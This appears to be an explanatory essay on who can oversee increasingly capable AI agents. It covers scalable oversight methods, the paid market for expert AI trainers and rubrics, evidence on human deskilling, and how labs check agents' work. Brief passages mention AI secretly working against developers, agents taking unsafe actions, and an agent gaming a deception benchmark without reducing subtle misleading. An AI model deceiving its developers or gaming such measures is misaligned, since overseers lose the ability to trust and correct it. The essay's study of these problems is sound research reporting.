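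The method is also much better at measuring an AI's average accuracy than at catching individual mistakes. In the example above, the specialists' rulings expose only 10 of the AI's 30 wrong diagnoses. Asking every specialist about every patient would expose all 30, but would take four times as many consultations. Each expert can have narrower knowledge, but the organisation needs more experts and more of their time.

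Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from answer keys, so nobody has yet shown that real specialists can rule out answers this reliably. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers could find a bug the same way, with each one ruling out the component they know. That could fail when the bug comes from how components interact. In the shop's double charge, the server correctly retries a request that seems to have failed, and the payment company correctly processes each request it receives. The engineers on each side could reasonably rule out their own component.

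### How much expertise have these methods replaced?

So far, AI help has replaced some of experts' reading and searching, and some of their factual knowledge on multiple-choice tests. None of these experiments shows that non-experts can judge a stronger AI's work as well as an expert could. The experiments with human judges also used short questions with a few possible answers. The payments manager has to decide whether several thousand lines of code are free of serious faults, and nobody can give him a short list containing the right answer.

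Breaking a large task into smaller questions might help, but some of those questions may still need an expert. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of judging how strongly one experiment indicates whether a future AI agent is secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about that, which would leave researchers without a reliable answer for testing non-experts.

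AI labs don't appear to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, says there is no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Some labs may use them without disclosing it.

Even if the methods worked much better, experts would still have to find out where they work. Before the shop let its payments manager approve code with an AI critic's help, an engineer could plant faults in some code changes and count how many the manager and critic caught. The shop would have to repeat the test whenever it adopted a new agent or critic, since a better agent might make mistakes that the manager and critic both miss.

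## What does the market for AI trainers pay for?

The specialists who write reference answers for oversight experiments belong to a much larger market. AI labs pay lawyers, doctors, programmers and many others to train and test their models, often through recruiting companies such as Mercor. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that as models grow more capable, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". He has a commercial interest in this being true, but the labs are spending a lot on experts, and what they buy may show where they still need human judgement.

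### What trainers do

In the simplest jobs, trainers type up recordings or mark objects in images. In others, they pick the better of two AI answers or assess answers about law and medicine.

Josh Dzieza's investigation for The Verge and *New York Magazine*, which NOTA6 presents in Chinese, follows a worker he calls Katya. On her first project for Mercor, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

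AI companies have paid professionals to write lists of what good work looks like in fields such as financial analysis and advertising. They need fewer of these lists for programming, where software can do much of the testing.

These lists are called rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for judging answers to a particular request. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing a rubric to designing the bar exam for lawyers.

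### How labs reuse an hour of expertise

Suppose a lab wants its model to handle this request from the online shop: "A customer says we charged her £40 twice for one order. What should we do?" A payments specialist writes four criteria and gives each a weight, which is negative for a serious mistake. An AI grader then checks two answers against the criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
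|---|---|---|---|
| Checks whether both payments went through or one is only a temporary hold | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends a unique identifier for each charge, to prevent a repeat | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a clear message to the customer | 2 | No | Yes |
| Tells the customer to dispute the payment with her bank | −4 | No | Yes |

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives a formula for turning these judgements into a score:

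score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

Answer A scores 8/10 = 0.8, and Answer B scores (3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.1. Someone who knew nothing about payments might prefer Answer B because it includes a message the shop could send straight away. The specialist knows that a temporary hold disappears without a refund, and that a bank dispute can cost the shop a fee.

During training, the model answers the same request many times and becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. The specialist doesn't have to read any of the answers.

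*Autorubric* (2026) shows how extensively a lab can reuse expert-curated grading criteria. It describes training a small model to follow complicated instructions, using 402 requests with an average of 7.4 criteria each, with a fifth of the requests held back for testing. The model wrote 12,800 answers over 50 training steps, with 32 requests per step and eight answers per request. An AI grader checked each answer against the criteria for its request, making about 95,000 yes-or-no judgements at a total cost of about $12.

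Each training rubric scored about 40 answers. If an expert needed an hour to write a rubric, writing all 321 would take 321 hours. Marking all 12,800 answers by hand, at five minutes each, would take 1,067 hours. The lab would have to pay for those marking hours again in the next training run, but it could reuse the rubrics for free.

The model's average score on the training requests rose over the first three passes through them and then fell. Its average score on the test requests rose from 0.756 to at most 0.795. The researchers used those same test requests to pick the best version, which probably inflated that score.

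Reuse also multiplies mistakes. If the payments specialist forgets about temporary holds, the grader will miss the same error in all 40 answers, whereas a person who marks one answer wrongly affects only that answer. So it can make sense for a lab to buy fewer hours of human judgement and pay more for each.

### From generalists to specialists

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, made this change abruptly. In September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its data annotation team, according to Business Insider's reporting, which Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* summarises. The company had asked the team on a Thursday night to take tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine. On the Friday night it told the people it was dismissing that it no longer needed most "generalist AI tutor positions". The often-repeated figure of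 a tenfold increase in specialists comes from xAI's own post on X that week, and was a plan.

Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bloomberg found listings in which recruiters offered civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour. Other listings offered up to $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

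AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job boards of many platforms. The table shows the median hourly rates advertised on 4 December 2026 at the highest-paying and lowest-paying platforms in each field.

| Field | Highest | Lowest | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
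| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

Some of these gaps exist because platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the median rate for law, medicine and finance was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. An advertised rate is therefore a poor measure of how much expertise a job takes.

### Where Mercor's money goes

The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* is the best source for Mercor's revenue because its reporters saw the company's financial documents. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Some later accounts describe the 70% as year-on-year growth, which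 would greatly understate how fast the business is growing.

The $614 million is gross revenue, or all the money customers paid, and most of it goes to the trainers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, puts their share at about two-thirds, which would be about $410 million in six months.

Larger revenue figures for Mercor are usually annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. The research firm Sacra estimates annualised revenue of $760 million at the end of 2025, $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion by the end of October.

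The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. This fits the other figures reasonably well, since revenue of $2 billion a year is about $5.5 million a day, and two-thirds of that is $3.7 million.

It also shows how far advertised rates can be from earnings. Four million dollars a day comes to about $930 a week per contractor. Mercor's average rate was $110 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, the average contractor would be working about eight and a half hours a week. Foody also says Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, so fewer than one in a hundred would be working at any one time.

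Paid work can also stop without warning. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists waiting for work and unpaid training time among the problems of data workers in the United States.

### Signs that labs may need fewer experts

In June 2026, xAI paused hiring of the specialists it had been recruiting since the start of the year, including accountants, scientists and comedians. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported this, citing people with knowledge of the matter. The pause may mean that xAI needed less expertise, but it could also have been planning to use contractors from outside firms, as its rivals mostly do. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training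 Team* (2026) reported that the Grok training team still included hundreds of experts.

Simulated environments could replace some human ratings. For the online shop, an environment would be a copy of its payment system with invented customers. An agent would try to refund the right person, and a program would then check the balances. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain settings. Mercor seems to take the possibility seriously, since in July it announced that it was buying Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating business software for agents to practise on. Mercor maintains that human experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law. Somebody who knows payments would still have to choose what the program checks, as with any other test of the shop's code.

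AI can write rubrics too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used AI models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, to avoid the cost of human annotation. The models worked from reference answers, so they still depended on somebody knowing the right answer. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, an AI compares pairs of answers during training and adds new criteria to an existing list. *RubricArmor* (2026) trains AI systems to write better rubrics.

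If AI also supplied the reference answers, labs would need experts mainly to settle disputes. Something like this already happened with the physics calculations described earlier, where specialists rechecked their own solutions after a model's answers differed from theirs.

Mercor expects to spend a smaller share of its revenue on contractors. 茄子 reports that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that Mercor forecasts 56% by 2030. At most 44% of revenue would then go to contractors, so their total pay could rise only if revenue grew by more than half.

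### What the spending says about oversight

Spending on AI trainers is only weak evidence that overseeing better AI takes more expertise, partly because labs buy expertise to teach models as well as to judge them. When a lawyer writes an ideal contract for a model to imitate, the lab is paying for skill in drafting contracts. That payment doesn't show how much a reviewer needs to know to check the model's next contract. Mercor's $614 million covers both teaching and judging.

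Spending on AI trainers can also rise because companies buy more hours of work rather than more knowledge. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue roughly quadrupled in the ten months to October 2026. If higher pay alone explained this, the average rate would have risen from about $28 an hour to $110. That is unlikely, because xAI was already offering its tutors $45 to $100 an hour in September 2025. Most of the growth probably came from selling more hours of work.

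Some of that work may be in new fields. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that public tests of AI agents covered only 208 of 923 American occupations, including 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. If a lab that already hired surgeons also hired pharmacists and physiotherapists, it would spend more on experts, but the new hires wouldn't need to know more than the surgeons did. New customers also increase spending on experts without requiring greater expertise. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants to sell to Chinese AI developers.

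High rates also partly reflect what people could earn elsewhere. A lab that needs one fact about employment law may have to pay a lawyer's rate, even if any lawyer could easily answer the question.

Still, the labs could hire generalists for much less, so they evidently think specialists are worth the extra money. This makes sense if people outside a field can't tell good specialist work from bad, as the GPQA results suggest. The market is therefore decent evidence that defining good work takes expertise, but much weaker evidence about who can check finished work once an expert has written the criteria.

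### When automation makes a job harder or easier

How automation affects the expertise a trainer needs depends on which parts of the job labs automate. Autor and Thompson (2025) set out a general theory of this in *Expertise*. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks of varying difficulty and assume that each worker must be able to do every task that machines haven't taken over.

If machines take over the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average. Fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations. If machines take over the harder tasks, workers with less expertise can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls.

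Their main example compares two kinds of clerk in the United States between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers mostly took over | Easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Harder ones, such as flagging items priced below a government minimum |
| Tasks that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
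| Jobs | 1.62 million → 1.11 million | 0.54 million → 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 → $18.17 | $14.30 → $12.43 |

MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* adds the example of taxi drivers, who used to need detailed knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, which increased the number of drivers and lowered their wages.

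Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across about 300 occupations, using the rarity of the words in job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each task required. They call the evidence "illustrative rather than definitive". They also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks' jobs may have fallen simply because faster clerks met all the demand for their work.

In AI training, marking an answer against a rubric is usually easier than writing the rubric, so when AI graders take over the marking, the work left for people requires more expertise. If AI also writes the rubrics, the expertise needed depends on what people still have to do. Checking that each criterion is clearly worded would take less expertise than writing it, but checking that the rubric leaves out nothing important, such as the temporary hold, would still take somebody who knows payments.

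The theory fits annotation imperfectly, because labs don't need each trainer to do every task. They can give image labelling to one person and legal questions to another. When a machine takes over the labelling, the labeller's job disappears without changing the lawyer's. Suppose 600 of xAI's 1,500 annotators had been specialists. Dismissing 500 generalists would have raised the specialists' share from 40% to 60%, even if no annotator had gained new skills and xAI had hired no experts.

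The theory also predicts that when a job starts to require more expertise, its pay will rise and its number of workers will fall. Yet PYMNTS reports that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. That suggests labs are adding work as well as changing it, which is consistent with Autor and Thompson's finding that occupations grew when they gained tasks.

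Their model also puts all expertise on a single scale, so that anyone who can do a hard task can do every easier one. But oversight often draws on different kinds of expertise. The shop's programmer and its payments manager, for example, each know things the other doesn't. If an AI took over the programmer's share of the checking, the shop would need less craft skill but just as much domain knowledge, and a single scale can't show that change as either a rise or a fall.

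## Do overseers lose the skills they need?

The lawyers, doctors and engineers whom AI labs hire as trainers mostly learned their fields by doing the work. If agents take over that work, today's experts may get out of practice and beginners may never become experts.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about people who supervise automated industrial systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator has to handle the hardest cases, such as unforeseen faults, after long periods of doing very little. Manual skills fade without use, so by then the operator may be out of practice. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often learned by running it by hand, and that later operators would not have done so. She thought the most reliable systems might need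 the most operator training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

At the online shop, an agent might fix every routine payment error for a year. Then a bank changes how it reports declined cards, the agent misreads the new codes, and an engineer who hasn't debugged payment software for months has to work out what went wrong.

### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic heard similar worries when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, which in turn requires coding skills that may fade if Claude does the coding. One employee was less concerned with being able to work without AI than with still being able to "safely use AI for the tasks that I care about".

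The interviews suggest how this could happen. An engineer who debugs a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code but learns from it how the system fits together. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask the AI. These people were losing craft skill and also the local knowledge that code reviewers increasingly need.

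The survey recorded what staff felt but didn't test their skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Some respondents weren't worried at all. One admitted to getting worse at software engineering but said the skills "could come back if they ever needed to".

That may be true of someone who has already learned the skills. A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" thought that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving. "Deskilling" can mean either that experts lose a skill or that newcomers never gain it, but only the experts have a skill to recover.

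### Do experts get worse without AI?

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Many patients have no adenomas, so this rate cannot reach 100%, unlike a reviewer's detection rate.

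*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI system on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 they did without AI (22.4%). At the earlier rate they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

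The study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

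The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. People who do unusually well in one period often do less well in the next, even if their skill hasn't changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy stayed the same.

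A later Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
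| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Adjusted for differences between patients, their results before they had AI and after it was removed were almost the same, so they seem to have neither gained nor lost skill. The experienced doctors' results barely changed, although the trial was too small to rule out a fall to about 23% after the AI was removed.

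The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, the doctors had developed a habit of waiting for the AI's prompts rather than lost an ability. That habit could still be dangerous when the AI misses something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on cancers that an AI had missed. Breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of them when reading alone, but only 39% when they could see the AI's prompts.

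A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' adenoma detection rate when they worked without AI. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who already had high detection rates even improved. But the study covered one centre, and its authors included developers of the AI system. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, doctors could be getting worse at finding the growths that matter most even if their adenoma detection rate holds steady.

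There is little good evidence that experts lose skills within months. Replying to letters about the Polish study, three of its authors called it "hypothesis-generating".

### Do beginners learn less?

The evidence about newcomers is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI. In a trial published by Anthropic in 2026, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

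The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer needs to work out why an agent's code fails. Anthropic's explanation is that people without AI made more mistakes with Trio and learned from fixing them.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

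| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
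| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last or grow over a career. Participants also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. An engineer who hands a whole task to an agent may see even less of the code than the participants who had the assistant write everything.

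Longer studies also find that the effect varies from person to person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment that Autor and colleagues ran with patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had previously used AI did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. AI may have helped some junior lawyers learn faster and replaced learning for others.

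Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice looked more AI-assisted, such as those who solved more problems at the first attempt, improved slightly less. A typical difference in how AI-assisted their practice looked was associated with a reduction in rating gain equal to about 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear loss among users who had also qualified for contests that ban AI. Because the study infers AI use from submission patterns, it is weak evidence about cause, but its results fit the idea that AI harms learning mainly when it replaces practice.

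### Fewer junior programmers

Newcomers also can't learn on the job if firms don't hire them. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), presented at the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines how hiring changed after a firm bought Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. The study covers 5,425 large firms that used GitHub's software for managing code.

Simply comparing firms with and without Copilot would be misleading, because growing firms were more likely to buy it. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates on which firms were due to review their existing GitHub contracts. GitHub had set these dates before it launched Copilot for businesses, and its sales staff could offer Copilot at each review. Firms with early review dates therefore tended to adopt it sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

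A year after a review, Copilot adoption was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and the logarithm of technical hiring was 0.087 lower. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the logarithm fell by 0.087 ÷ 0.193 = 0.45 at firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, which is a fall in hiring of about 36% (*e*<sup>−0.45</sup> ≈ 0.64). The same method gives a 45% fall in the hiring of junior software engineers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 85%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

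New hires in coding-heavy jobs also became more senior on average, but this could be because firms hired fewer juniors, not more senior engineers. Similarly, dismissing generalists could raise the share of specialists at xAI.

A weak economy is one rival explanation, since junior hiring is more sensitive to the economy than senior hiring. Raymond and Dillon compare firms in the same month, which removes the part of a downturn that affects them all equally. Contract reviews might also prompt firms to cut costs or buy other software. But hiring didn't fall for accountants, financial analysts, or juniors who run computer systems, so general cost-cutting is unlikely. Cuts to software development budgets alone could still produce the same pattern.

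Firms cut hiring most in jobs that involved a lot of coding. After accounting for this, the researchers found no clear additional effect of being junior. Firms seem to have hired fewer juniors because junior jobs consisted largely of writing code, which is also how juniors used to learn.

The data end in June 2025 and mostly capture the effects of early coding assistants, before agents were common. Some of the juniors these firms didn't hire may have found similar work at smaller firms, which the study doesn't cover. If they didn't, the shortage of experienced reviewers will appear only years later. The online shop can save money by hiring a senior engineer trained by another company, but this stops working if every company does it.

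### Reasons for optimism

AI can also teach. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think. Yao also cites a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which workers who had used an AI assistant were faster even during outages than they had been before they started using it.

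In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), doctors who had trained with AI later found adenomas in 35.5% of the colonoscopies they performed without it, compared with 30.3% for doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI's frequent prompts may have taught trainees to look more carefully. But the study had only three doctors in each group and didn't assign them at random.

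Some software developers also say they learn from AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, respondents described learning new skills and taking on work they couldn't do before. The researchers warn, however, that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. A developer who uses an agent in an unfamiliar field may therefore need to judge the result before learning enough to do so.

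Reviewing could itself be practice. One Anthropic employee estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code, so they may read more code than before. But people learn best when they find out whether they were right. A programmer whose own code crashes finds out immediately, while a reviewer who approves a bug that charges customers twice may not hear about it for weeks. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the highest scorers questioned the AI about code it had written, while the lowest scorers let it do the checking. So reviewing may teach people only if they do the checking themselves.

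Finally, some skills may stop mattering. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out individual instructions for the processor. Compilers now produce those instructions from more readable code, and most programmers never look at them. Several Anthropic employees compared AI to this change, though one pointed out that most engineers had lost their deep understanding of how programs use memory.

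The comparison is limited because a compiler translates a language with exact rules, while an agent has to guess what an English request means. If the shop asks for code that "retries failed payments", the agent must decide what counts as a failure. The shop's engineers can probably forget Python's syntax without harm, but until tests or proofs reliably catch wrong guesses, someone has to understand what happens when a connection drops during a payment.

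### What data would settle the question?

Most of these studies test whether people can do a task without AI, but oversight depends more on whether they can catch the AI's mistakes. A company could randomly assign new engineers either to work mainly through agents or to spend part of each week coding by hand. After two or three years, it could test both groups on writing code unaided and on finding subtle faults planted in an agent's work.

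| How engineers who worked mainly through agents compare | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Worse at writing code and at finding faults | Bainbridge's worry applies, and reviewers need practice at the work itself |
| Worse at writing code, equally good at finding faults | Writing code by hand is going the way of assembly language |
| Equally good at both | Working with agents provides enough practice |

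To study experts, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. Testing the doctors as soon as the AI is switched off, and again a few months later, would help distinguish a habit from a lost skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. Regular records could reveal a slow decline that a three-month study would miss.

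Researchers could find out whether there will be enough experts by following people who looked for their first programming job after 2023. It would be reassuring if most found work elsewhere and reached senior roles at the usual rate. If many left programming and senior engineers' pay rose sharply a few years later, companies would probably have trained too few replacements.

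## How should AI labs staff oversight?

AI labs have to decide who should check their agents' work before long-term studies are done, because agents already write most of the code at leading labs. Agents also do a growing share of the research, including research that shapes the next generation of agents.

### How much work there is to check

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

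Useful work has probably grown more slowly than code. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated roughly a fourfold increase in output. But all the code needs checking, useful or not. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would need a full eight-hour day to read eight times as much at the same pace.

At OpenAI, agents now do whole research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed without human help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, rather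 than from better agents.

On these figures, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and somebody had to notice which ones. Researchers can't watch every run. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays), so a researcher who did nothing but watch for eight hours would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent activity.

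### Who does the checking?

The labs disclose much more about what agents do than about who checks their work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), people still choose what the company works on and which findings are worth following up, and they have the final say on expanding, halting or releasing a system. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

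InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) summarises a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang about how a team built ChatGPT's advertising product with Codex, the company's coding agent, and no human-written code. The team used sandboxes (isolated environments that limit the damage an agent can do) and several layers of tests, and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang also described sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents, and advised other companies to adopt agents gradually.

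Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example from The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Only the final decision was left to the engineer, and someone in that position could easily say yes without checking the diagnosis.

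Neither lab appears to have published how many people review agents' work, what those people must know, or what share of faults they catch. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the labs have enough reviewers with the right expertise.

### Can AI take over the judging?

Labs already use AI for some judgements. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic's 26% figure relies partly on ratings by Claude. AI judgement may work well when a task has a clear result, but research also involves choosing between projects before anyone knows the results.

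Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can make that choice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

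The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time. For 50 of the pairs, a researcher from the other discussion had scored both proposals, and agreement on those pairs was 83%.

A score of 60% is weak evidence of any ability. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in 25, and several models took the test, so one could have reached 60% by luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general work as agents, scored near chance.

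However, the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody has run the experiments to see which were worthwhile. The experts also disagreed a lot at first, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before the discussions. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident preferences after discussion, and to 77% only for pairs with a large gap in scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

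Models may do better on other kinds of judgement. Claude Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

### Research with a measurable target

AI agents have already done well on alignment research with measurable results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Each failure already had public benchmarks, so the agents could propose a training method and data, then measure whether the failure became less common. The agents also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

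The agents' strongest methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced methods that did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from didn't help.

The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had only one attempt and their methods were compared with the agents' best. Still, the results suggest that a lab can let agents search for solutions without an expert guiding each step, if experts have already built a good benchmark for success. If a deception benchmark tests only for obvious lies, for example, an agent could improve the score without making the model less likely to mislead people in subtler ways.

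frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes a division of labour on these lines. Agents would take the tasks with a numerical result, even if people didn't fully trust them, because anyone could check the number. People would decide which numbers are worth improving, work out how AI systems might cause harm, and interpret surprising results.

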